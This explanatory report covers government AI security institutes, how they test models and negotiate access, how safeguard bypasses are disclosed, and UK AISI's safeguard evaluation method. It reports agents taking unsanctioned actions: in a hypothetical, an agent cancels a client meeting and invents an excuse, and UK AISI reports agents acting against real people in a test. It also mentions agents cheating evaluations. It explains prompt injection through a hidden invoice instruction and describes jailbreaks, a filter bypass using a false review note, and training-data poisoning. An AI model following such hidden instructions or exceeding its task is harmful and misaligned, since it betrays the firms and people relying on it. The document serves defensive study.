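# Government AI security institutes and the security of deployed AI systems

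## What the institutes are and what they mean by the security of an AI system

An AI security institute is a technical body inside a government that tests advanced AI systems and studies the harm they could do. Its staff obtain a model from the company that built it, often before its public release. They attack it or set it tasks under controlled conditions, then report the results to ministers and the company and publish some of them. The UK and the United States each founded an institute in November 2023, and both have since removed the word "safety" from its name. Several other countries have also set up institutes.

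A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product that takes in text, and often images or sound, and produces text, which can include commands for other software. A developer is a company that trains models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or products, such as an insurer that answers customers through a chatbot built on another company's model. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps by using tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line. The institutes call a structured test of a model or AI system an evaluation. Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission.

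### The UK's AI Security Institute

The British institute (UK AISI) grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team set up some months earlier. Its founding document, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), says its mission is to prevent sudden progress in AI from catching the UK and the rest of the world unprepared. The institute was given three functions: evaluating advanced systems, doing basic research on safety, and passing information between companies, governments and researchers. The department wanted a state body because most evaluations of the leading models took place inside the companies that made them, where nobody outside could verify the results, and because tests that touch on national security require secret knowledge that only governments hold.

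According to the same document, UK AISI is not a regulator, does not declare any system "safe", and takes no responsibility for decisions to release a model. A UK AISI evaluation therefore gives the developer no certificate, and a deployer should not treat the announcement of an evaluation as one.

The government changed the name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute in February 2025. Security had been in scope from the beginning, so the change is easier to see in what was later left out. In 2023 the department planned evaluations of bias, discrimination and effects on democracy alongside those of weapons and cyber attacks. By June 2026 the institute no longer included bias among the examples of its research, which were cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment (whether systems behave as intended), control (how to oversee systems that do not), autonomy, influence on people and the resilience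 of society.

UK AISI is part of the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. It belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology until July 2026. On 22 July the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke that department up, and responsibility for UK AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). The government's official listing for the AI Security Institute also places it there, but the institute's own website was still out of date at the end of November 2026. The footer beneath the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), by its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, named the old department. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chairs UK AISI, criticised the move, warning that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, as Raconteur's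 *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reported in July. At the end of September, Jade Leung, who had helped to set up the institute, gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

UK AISI is large for a body of this kind. In May 2024 its technical team had just over 30 researchers. Two years later the institute reported more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year in funding, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column of September 2026, said the government had granted the institute £240 million the previous year and described it as the best-funded agency of its type in the world. In October 2026 the government promised an additional £120 million, according to AFP's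 *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

### The US centre at NIST

The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The Biden administration founded it as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* described the change as a turn towards competitiveness and foreign threats. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that Lutnick had explained the idea a week earlier, saying that companies wanted somewhere to have a model checked and that "we're not going to regulate it".

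In late September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and by early November the body had taken its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, but TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* pointed out that the order gave the new term the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI. An "SI system" in the centre's documents is therefore an ordinary AI system.

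The remit has changed less than the name. In its description of the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, NIST gives the centre these tasks:

- to be industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing and joint research;
- to write guidelines on measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and to help industry develop voluntary standards;
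- to sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, above all in cyber security, biology and chemical weapons;
- to assess foreign rivals' systems, including for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off;
- to defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and to work for US dominance of international standards.

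The last of these gives the centre a trade policy task, which is relevant when reading its comparisons of American and Chinese models. Much of what the institutes publish is guidance or research, not formal standards. A formal standard is a document that a recognised standards body has adopted through its own procedure, while guidance is advice that an organisation issues without that process. Not everything with NIST's name on it comes from the centre. NIST (2026) presented CAISI and the Information Technology Laboratory, an older part of the agency, as separate AI programmes.

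By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* called the centre "tiny" and put its allocation in November 2026 at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. It had no permanent leader at the time. The centre and UK AISI have often worked together. They agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, and in September 2025 NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* credited their joint testing with security improvements at both companies.

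### The international network

Ten members formed a network of such institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. It was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members differ considerably in size and legal form.

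- Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, sits in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that also works on cyber security.
- Singapore gave the role to an existing research centre, the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University.
- South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside a state laboratory, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute.
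- Canada's institute, also of November 2024, belongs to the federal industry department and funds outside researchers as well as government ones.
- France's INESIA, created in early 2025, joins existing public bodies, among them the national cyber security agency and the computing research institute Inria.
- Australia's AI Safety Institute is the newest of the group.
- The EU AI Office is a part of the European Commission and enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

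The network cannot bind its members. They compare methods, draft shared practices for evaluations and sometimes run tests together. In July 2025, a joint exercise tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security threats. The network met in Seoul in July 2026. Much of the cooperation takes place under agreements between pairs of institutes. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* announces one such agreement, signed in Canberra in May 2026, which covers sharing information on the capabilities of new models, joint research and staff exchanges.

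### Cyber security agencies and regulators

Governments had cyber security agencies long before they had AI institutes. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, advises organisations on protecting their networks and helps them when attackers get in. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does similar work in the United States for federal civilian networks and critical infrastructure such as power and water. Both agencies treat AI as another tool for attackers and another kind of software to defend. A company that finds an intruder in its systems goes to the NCSC or CISA, even if the intruder got in through a chatbot.

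The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters report of 30 November 2026, describes two warnings that show how the NCSC and UK AISI divide their work. The NCSC told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years. UK AISI wrote to the prime minister about the technology itself, warning that present safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The two also published joint work in September 2025 on whether the cyber security practice of reporting software flaws could be adapted to flaws in AI safeguards.

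Unlike a regulator, neither institute has rules it can enforce. AP compared the US centre with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and then prescribes safety standards for manufacturers. UK AISI and CAISSI can test a model when its developer gives them access, but they cannot demand access or prescribe standards. This was still so at the end of November 2026, when the prime minister "asked" AI companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by UK AISI, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The EU AI Office is the exception within the network, since the AI Act allows the Commission to request information from developers, evaluate their models and fine them. Deployers have their own regulators. For example, if a British firm's assistant leaks customers' personal data, the Information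 Commissioner can fine the firm regardless of what any institute found about the model.

### Three questions under one word

"AI security" can refer to at least three different problems, with different attackers and different victims.

Subversion occurs when an attacker turns an AI system against the people who rely on it. Suppose a small firm uses an assistant that reads its incoming email. A stranger sends an invoice containing a line of white text on a white background, which tells the assistant to forward the last ten messages from the bank to an outside address. A person would not see the line, but the assistant reads it and may obey. In this kind of attack, called prompt injection, a system follows instructions hidden in material it reads, such as an email or a web page. When an attacker uses prompt injection to make an agent act on his behalf, the institutes call it agent hijacking.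 The victim is the firm, and the attack can work even if the model has no dangerous knowledge. A backdoor is also a form of subversion, but somebody plants the weakness before the firm installs the product.

Misuse occurs when a user gets an AI system's help to attack other people. For example, a fraudster might ask a chatbot for a hundred text messages in the style of a delivery company and the code for a fake payment page. Developers try to prevent misuse with safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, or banning accounts. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across many such requests. Evaluators measure how much a model could contribute to an attack without safeguards, and how much effort it takes to get past them. To measure the first, they often use a cyber range, a simulated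 computer network where attacks can be tried without harming anyone.

The remaining problem, unsanctioned action, involves no attacker. An agent takes an unsanctioned action when it acts outside the task and limits its operator set. For example, an office manager asks an agent to free up her Friday afternoon by changing internal meetings only, and it cancels a client meeting and emails the client an invented excuse. An ordinary mistake, such as a bad summary of a report, does not count. The boundary is less clear in practice, because people seldom write down every limit they take for granted. If the manager had said nothing about clients, one could argue over whether the agent broke a rule or filled a gap in its instructions. The institutes treat unsanctioned action as a current problem. In 2026 the AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained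 unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

These problems partly overlap. A jailbreak subverts a safeguard for the sake of misuse, which is one reason people confuse it with prompt injection. The hostile text in a jailbreak usually comes from the user, while in a prompt injection it comes from an outsider whose words reach the system through something it reads. Still, a good result on one problem is weak evidence about the others. A model that firmly refuses to discuss nerve agents may follow a hidden instruction in an invoice, and a model too weak to help any hacker can delete the wrong folder. The remedies also differ. Refusals and account bans work against misuse but do almost nothing for the office manager. Tight permissions limit the damage from both a hijacked agent and one that exceeds its instructions.

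UK AISI's programme has covered all three problems since 2023, when the department listed the misuse of capabilities, the security of systems and loss of control as separate priorities for evaluation. CAISI's published remit covers subversion and misuse at length but has no item on agents that exceed their task unprompted, although the centre has published research on a closely related problem, agents that cheat in evaluations.

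### A model and a deployed AI system

A deployed AI system, which is what a company buys or builds, is a model together with the instructions, tools, data, permissions, filters and monitoring around it in real use. For example, when an employee types "answer the supplier about the late delivery" into the email assistant, the application collects the company's standing instructions, the request, the supplier's messages and perhaps a contract from a shared folder, and passes all of it to the model as one long text. The model returns either a reply or a command, such as "search the mailbox for the order number". If it returns a command, the application checks whether the assistant is allowed to carry it out. If so, the application runs the command, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the reply is sent. An attacker could try to get in at almost any point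 in this process.

| Part of the assistant | What it does | Who could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming email and attachments | Supply the material the assistant reads | Anyone who knows the address |
| Shared files, calendar, web pages | Supply background the assistant looks up | Staff, suppliers with a link, owners of the websites |
| Memory | Keeps notes from earlier sessions | Anyone whose text the assistant saves |
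| Standing instructions | Set the assistant's role and limits | An insider, or an intruder with an administrator's password |
| Tools | Send mail, book meetings, open files | The tools' suppliers, or whoever has hijacked the assistant |
| Permissions | Fix which mailboxes and actions are open to it | An insider, or an intruder with an administrator's password |
| The employee's account | Gives orders to the assistant | Anyone who steals the login |
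| Filters and monitoring | Block or flag suspicious text and actions | Anyone free to try many wordings until one passes |
| The model | Turns text into replies and commands | Someone who plants text in its training data, or breaks into the developer |

The deployer controls most of these parts, and the developer controls the model. Both need to consider the bottom row, because joint work by UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, published in October 2025, suggested that planting harmful material in training data may be easier than people had believed.

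The attack succeeds only if the hidden line in the invoice reaches the model, the model follows it, the permissions let the assistant open the bank's messages and send mail to an unknown address, and the monitoring fails to stop the message. If the company had required an employee's approval for mail to new addresses, that could have stopped the attack even if the model still followed the hidden line. Two firms running the same model can therefore have very different exposure to attack.

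Developers frequently supply models to the US centre with safeguards reduced or removed, as NIST explained in May 2026. Testing these models is a sensible way to study misuse because it shows what an attacker could obtain if the safeguards failed. The results do not describe the product that a customer buys, and they are even less applicable to the assistant that the customer builds around it.

Tests of attacks usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal under stated conditions. Those conditions, including how many attempts the attacker can make, matter as much as the rate. An attacker who can send one email containing a hidden instruction can generally send twenty. If each has a 5% chance of succeeding, independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

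## Agreeing access, disclosure and publication

UK AISI and the US centre cannot require developers to provide a model, so they must negotiate the terms of every test. The institute and the developer must agree which version the testers will get, whether they get it before or after release, and how much they may see of its safeguards. They must also agree who will be told about a flaw, how soon the developer will fix it, and what either side may publish.

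### What the two sides settle beforehand

In 2024, a year into its work, the UK AI Security Institute described the access it wanted in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. It wanted both the version of each model that customers will use, which refuses harmful requests, and a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse. It also wanted to switch filters on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further on a particular task).

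A model's final version may not be ready until shortly before release, so UK AISI considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one the developer will sell. It had no settled way to decide how similar the proxy had to be. A deployer should check which version an institute tested, because results from a proxy apply to the product only as far as the two behave alike.

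Time limits what testers can find. UK AISI sorted its tests into three tiers:

- automated tests, which take a few days to run and one to two weeks with checks and a report;
- tests that add manual work, such as devising new attacks for the model at hand, which take one to two weeks;
- full red teaming by experts, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps human volunteers, which can take several weeks.

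A worrying result in one tier of testing is supposed to trigger the next. If a developer hands over a model ten days before launch, there is in practice no time for the third tier. To save time, UK AISI writes its experiments, scoring rules and a draft report before the model arrives. This also makes it harder to adjust a test to suit the result.

Both sides have confidential information to protect. UK AISI tests unreleased commercial products, so it gives each company and each exercise a code name and restricts information to staff who need it. In return, it wants a guarantee that the developer will not log its prompts, because the developer could train its next model on the test questions, after which a good score would mean very little. But the developer needs some detail of an attack to fix the weakness, and in 2024 UK AISI was still working out how much to share. It had also not decided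 how to tell a company about a finding that touches on national security.

In the United States, NIST said in May 2026 that evaluators from across government may join its tests and that they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems.

Deployers are not party to either arrangement. An insurer whose chatbot runs on the tested model learns of a flaw only if the developer or the institute publishes it. Even Parliament has had difficulty arranging a meeting with UK AISI. The Business and Trade Committee (2026), a committee of British MPs, complained to the institute's director on 7 September that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

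### Levels of access

"Access" can range from an ordinary customer account to the developer's internal design documents. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the access the company gave the two institutes, which covered nearly everything in the table below.

| What the testers get | What they can conclude | What they still cannot tell |
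|---|---|---|
| The public product | An attack that works here will work for an outsider | Why an attack failed, or how close it came |
| A model without safeguards | What an attacker could obtain if every safeguard failed | How hard it is to get past the safeguards |
| Prototypes of safeguards | Which weaknesses the developer can remove before launch | Whether the released version has the same weaknesses |
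| Filter scores | Which changes of wording bring an attack closer to passing | How long the search would take without the scores |
| Design documents | Whether the protection has gaps by design | Whether an outsider would guess where the gaps are |

The filters are Anthropic's "constitutional classifiers", separate models that check a conversation for signs of a jailbreak. Each one scores how suspicious a text is, and the system blocks the text if the score is too high. Customers find out only whether a request went through, but the government testers saw the scores as they worked. They also received lists of known weaknesses and of the exact requests the company prohibits, and they could develop an attack on an unprotected model before trying it against increasingly strong defences.

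According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI was similarly open. It gave UK AISI helpful-only models and the written reasoning its safety monitor produces before deciding, and the institute found more than a dozen flaws. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies shared tools and details of safeguards that they keep from the public.

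A simplified example shows why the scores matter. Suppose a harmful request has ten parts, the attacker can word each part in four ways, and only one combination gets past the filter. An attacker who learns only that the request was "blocked" may have to try all 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million. If the attacker can also see the score, they can change one part at a time and keep the wording that lowers it most, which takes at most 40 attempts if the parts act independently. Real filters are less predictable, but seeing the score is still a large advantage. Outsiders also risk losing their accounts with each failed attempt.

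Anthropic presents its experience as a reason to give testers more access, and it is a good reason if the aim is to find flaws. But because a government team with that access starts with information about the system that a criminal would lack, the hours it needs are a poor estimate of the hours a criminal would need.

There are two reasons not to discount such results too heavily. The first is that finding an attack can be much harder than using it. For example, the government testers found that text could get past Anthropic's filters if it included a false note claiming a human had already reviewed it. The weakness has since been patched, but anyone who had heard of it could have used it. The second reason is that outsiders are numerous and have no deadline, while an institute may have a few weeks. Deep access is better for finding weaknesses, while tests on the public product give a better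 idea of how soon an outsider might find them.

### One test or continuing work

A single test before release covers a known model at a known time, its results can be compared with those of earlier models, and the developer can still delay the launch. But the result goes out of date. UK AISI said a model should be tested again if the developer connects it to new tools such as web search, lets it handle longer texts, or opens fine-tuning to customers, or if outside researchers find a new way around its safeguards. Several of these changes can happen without a change in the model's name.

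Anthropic came to prefer ongoing collaboration with the institutes to separate tests. Its staff and the institutes' testers were in daily contact during critical phases, and the company says the testers found more complex flaws because they came to know its systems better. This is the company's own assessment, and nobody has compared the results with what a series of separate tests would have found. The claim is still plausible, since attackers also learn from failed attempts and try again.

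Working closely with a company makes an institute somewhat less independent of it. After a year, government staff have helped to shape the safeguards they are evaluating, and they have more to lose if the company ends the arrangement. An institute with a small staff also has less time to work with other developers.

A single well-prepared test is often enough to measure what a model can do, until the model changes. Testers need to attack safeguards repeatedly, because attackers' methods change even when the model does not. Anthropic adds another source of reports, the public bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders for the flaws they find. Bounties bring in many people with varied ideas, though few of them know the system as well as a government tester does.

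### Reporting flaws in safeguards

Software companies have had a procedure for handling reports of security flaws for decades. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the company privately, the company gets a limited time to repair it, often a few months, and the researcher may then publish. If several companies have the same flaw, a coordinator can warn them all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite CERT/CC, a coordination centre at the Software Engineering Institute that has done this since 1988.

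In *From bugs to bypasses* (September 2025), UK AISI and the NCSC considered how much of this procedure would work for AI safeguards. They started from the NCSC's Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit. As Professional Security reported, they also drew on UK AISI's experience of judging a public red-teaming contest for agents, and they suggested principles for two kinds of programme. A safeguard bypass bounty programme rewards people who find a way around a safeguard, while a safeguard bypass disclosure programme gives them a place to report it.

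Much of the advice from the NCSC and UK AISI would be familiar to any software company. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarised it as defining what counts as a success, finding and dealing with weaknesses internally before inviting the public, and giving each report an identifier so that staff can track and reproduce it. The two bodies warned that sorting the reports could take considerable effort and that developers should have sound basic security first. They also stressed that a disclosure programme does not in itself make a model more secure.

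The procedure carries over fairly well, but the flaws are different, and the NCSC and UK AISI left open several questions that software companies can usually answer.

The severity of a vulnerability depends on where the model is deployed, which the person reporting it often does not know. A method that makes a model write attack code is a minor problem in a homework helper but dangerous in an agent with command-line access.

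A jailbreak can be harder to fix than a faulty line of code, which a programmer can correct and then check. A developer that blocks one wording of a jailbreak may leave many similar wordings open, and a filter broad enough to catch them all may also refuse innocent requests. Within one business day, OpenAI fixed flaws in its ChatGPT Agent that combined ordinary software weaknesses with hijacking, whereas Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to one universal jailbreak. Google has argued that jailbreaks need long-term work and do not suit disclosure programmes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

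One jailbreak may work on the models of several companies. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, called this a coordination problem that no single vendor can solve. Bounty programme terms make coordination harder. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's main programme forbids participants to disclose a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the flaw has been fixed, and OpenAI's puts all findings under a confidentiality agreement. A researcher who has reported a flaw to one company may therefore be unable to warn the others.

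*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reports of any kind and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks specific to AI. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper had emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received an automated reply.

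Both men have a stake in the matter, since they are campaigning for an independent clearing house that would grade jailbreaks and pass them on to every affected company, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers. But the confidentiality rules they complain about are in the companies' own terms, and some developers have begun to make changes. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government suspended access to it because of an alleged jailbreak for cyber attacks. Anthropic then opened an unpaid reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks of that model. Anyone can use it without a confidentiality agreement, publish once they have agreed the timing with the company, and report the same flaw to other vendors. Anthropic also published a severity scale for cyber jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. These measures answer two of the questions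 from 2025, but only for cyber attacks.

Unlike users of ordinary software, deployers who reach a model through the developer's servers have nothing to install when the developer repairs the model's safeguards. The repair protects all of them at once. However, they may never hear about the flaw, so they cannot check whether anyone used it against them. A company that runs its own copy of a downloadable model gets no automatic repair.

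### The access dispute of September and October 2026

These arrangements depend on testers having access to the model. In September 2026, UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had no access to Claude Mythos 5.1, then Anthropic's newest model, but that it still tested some of the world's most capable models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

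On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Its sources were a senior administration official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* noted that a British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

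The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quoted the official as saying that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners. That makes some sense, because a government will want to repair its own systems before more people can use a model that can find unknown weaknesses in software. The official also said that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. UK AISI's early test of Astra does not necessarily contradict him, since the Americans may have finished their own review first.

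The British testers lost access without anyone breaking a law, because the developers had provided their models voluntarily. A request from their own government was apparently enough to make at least one of them stop. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) pointed out that changing this would require legislation. Even a British law might not settle a case like this one, in which the company is American and its own government wants the model kept in the United States.

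The White House reversed course in October. On the 11th the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported him as saying that a recent summit with King Charles III had helped bring about the talks. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

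Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote that access returned after 17 days, but that is the time between the two newspaper reports, on 24 September and 11 October. The White House must have made its request before the first report, and UK AISI was already without Mythos 5.1 when de Zoete wrote to Parliament. The extent of the loss is also unclear. The Indian Express observed that ministers never confirmed a loss beyond Mythos 5.1.

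The extent of the recovery is just as uncertain. The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not say whether UK AISI had received Mythos 5.1. No organisation outside the United States had that model in September, so Anthropic had not singled the institute out. When the model launched, Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek account of the Politico story.

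Deployers should be careful about what they infer when UK AISI has published nothing about a model, because the reason may be diplomatic and unrelated to the model's quality.

### Voluntary tests in Washington, legal powers in Brussels

The American request came after a summer of closer White House interest in testing. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, and officials completed the framework by the deadline at the beginning of August. In *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, Stanciuc (2026) wrote that the tests, done before a model's wider release, assess how well it can carry out cyber attacks.

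Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose the framework, the measures it uses or the date when companies would start using it. A buyer who hears that a model has been through the American tests therefore cannot know what the testers tried or what result would have worried them. Even if the details were public, they would reveal little about whether somebody could hijack an assistant built on the model, because the framework covers cyber attacks by the model.

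The European Commission has had legal powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows its AI Office to evaluate a model if the developer's documents are not enough to show compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. The Commission can request access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

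| | US framework | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer refuse? | Yes | Not without risking a fine |
| Subject of the tests | Ability to carry out cyber attacks | Compliance with the Act, systemic risks |
| When | Before wider release | When the Act's conditions for an evaluation are met |
| Are the rules public? | No | Yes |

The European power is formally stronger, but it is meant for enforcement. It does not provide for routine testing of every new model before launch, which UK AISI's agreements aim for. It also covers only models that developers put on the EU market, so it gives no obvious authority over a model available solely to American organisations.

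The American framework may be less voluntary than it looks, because companies that depend on the White House's goodwill have reason to take its invitations seriously. Anthropic appears to have complied with the request to keep Mythos 5.1 from the British, even though that request, like the framework, had no published legal force.

### The US centre stops publishing

The executive order also affected the publication of test results. CAISI, as the US centre was then called, used to publish some of its assessments. In the spring of 2026, for instance, it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on 285 hacking challenges and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. In June, administration officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop issuing such reports while the government carried out the order. *White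 House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, attributes this account to people familiar with the matter, who also said that the White House had instructed CAISI to take down its announcement of the May agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The testing continued in private.

The centre was losing its leaders at the same time. In April the White House had asked a new head, a former Anthropic researcher, to resign after only a few days in the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

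By then the White House had become more involved in the centre's daily work. On 12 October The Information reported a plan to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, whose secretary had six months earlier invited the two men to help manage the centre. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

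Critics regard this as a loss of independence. Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), a reprint of the AP story, explained that they fear officials could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, made a broader objection in the Spanish version published by América TeVé. He argued that if the government treats model safety as a matter of national security, it will keep its decisions secret and neglect consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

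Others expect the centre to gain standing. Staff who work close to the president's advisers may have more say in decisions about powerful models, and perhaps a better chance of getting funding. OpenAI had already called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities.

Both could turn out to be right, since a body can become more influential inside government and less useful to everyone outside it. So far there is better evidence that the centre has become less useful to outsiders. It has stopped publishing assessments, while its budget was still small in November. However, nobody has produced a case in which officials changed a finding.

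The halt in publication was also supposed to apply while the government carried out the June order, but it continued after the testing framework was ready at the beginning of August. Members of Congress began asking that month why the reports had stopped, and on 8 November AP reported that the centre was still not publishing its research. UK AISI published two studies on 26 October, according to its list of publications. A company that wants a government's view of a new model now depends mainly on UK AISI, and therefore on the access that the White House interrupted in September.

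## Testing the safeguards of a deployed model

When the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gets access to a model, it tests, among other things, how well the developer's safeguards prevent misuse. Its *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published in February 2025, recommends a five-step method to developers and draws on the institute's own tests of systems such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In May 2025, UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduced a worked example in which an imaginary company applies the method to an AI assistant. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) give the full example in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The method does not cover theft of the model, and it was not designed for agent hijacking, which needs different tests.

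### The five steps

The developer first states what its safeguards must prevent. Its usage policy might say that users are not allowed to carry out cyber attacks with the model. UK AISI asks the developer to turn this into a requirement that the safeguards make users unable to do so, because testers can check whether the safeguards meet it. The developer should also specify the attackers. In UK AISI's worked example, they are "novices", people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks on an attempt to cause large-scale harm. Safeguards that stop a novice might not stop a state laboratory, so a test result means little without a description of the attacker.

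In the second step, the developer lists its safeguards. UK AISI distinguishes three kinds. System safeguards stop users from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep dangerous users out, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two kinds effective over time. The imaginary company in the example uses all three.

| Safeguard | Kind | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | System | Teaches the model to turn down harmful requests |
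| Input and output filters | System | Block harmful requests and harmful answers |
| Identity checks | Access | Make it hard to open a new account after a ban |
| Bans and reports to the police | Access | Remove users who keep making suspicious requests |
| Payments for reported jailbreaks | Maintenance | Bring new attacks to the company's attention |
| Daily updates | Maintenance | Retrain the model and filters on newly found jailbreaks |

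The third step is to gather evidence. In the simplest test, the developer sends the system a fixed set of harmful requests and counts the refusals. This test is easy to run and repeat, but unlike red teamers and automated attack programs, it cannot adapt when an attempt fails.

Testers need to attack the whole system as well as its parts. Suppose that, when tested separately, refusal training stops 90% of harmful requests and a filter stops 95%. If the two failed independently, only 0.5% would get past both. But an attacker who finds a way to disguise requests from both will get through nearly every time. UK AISI also recommends that outsiders either gather some of the evidence or check what the developer has gathered.

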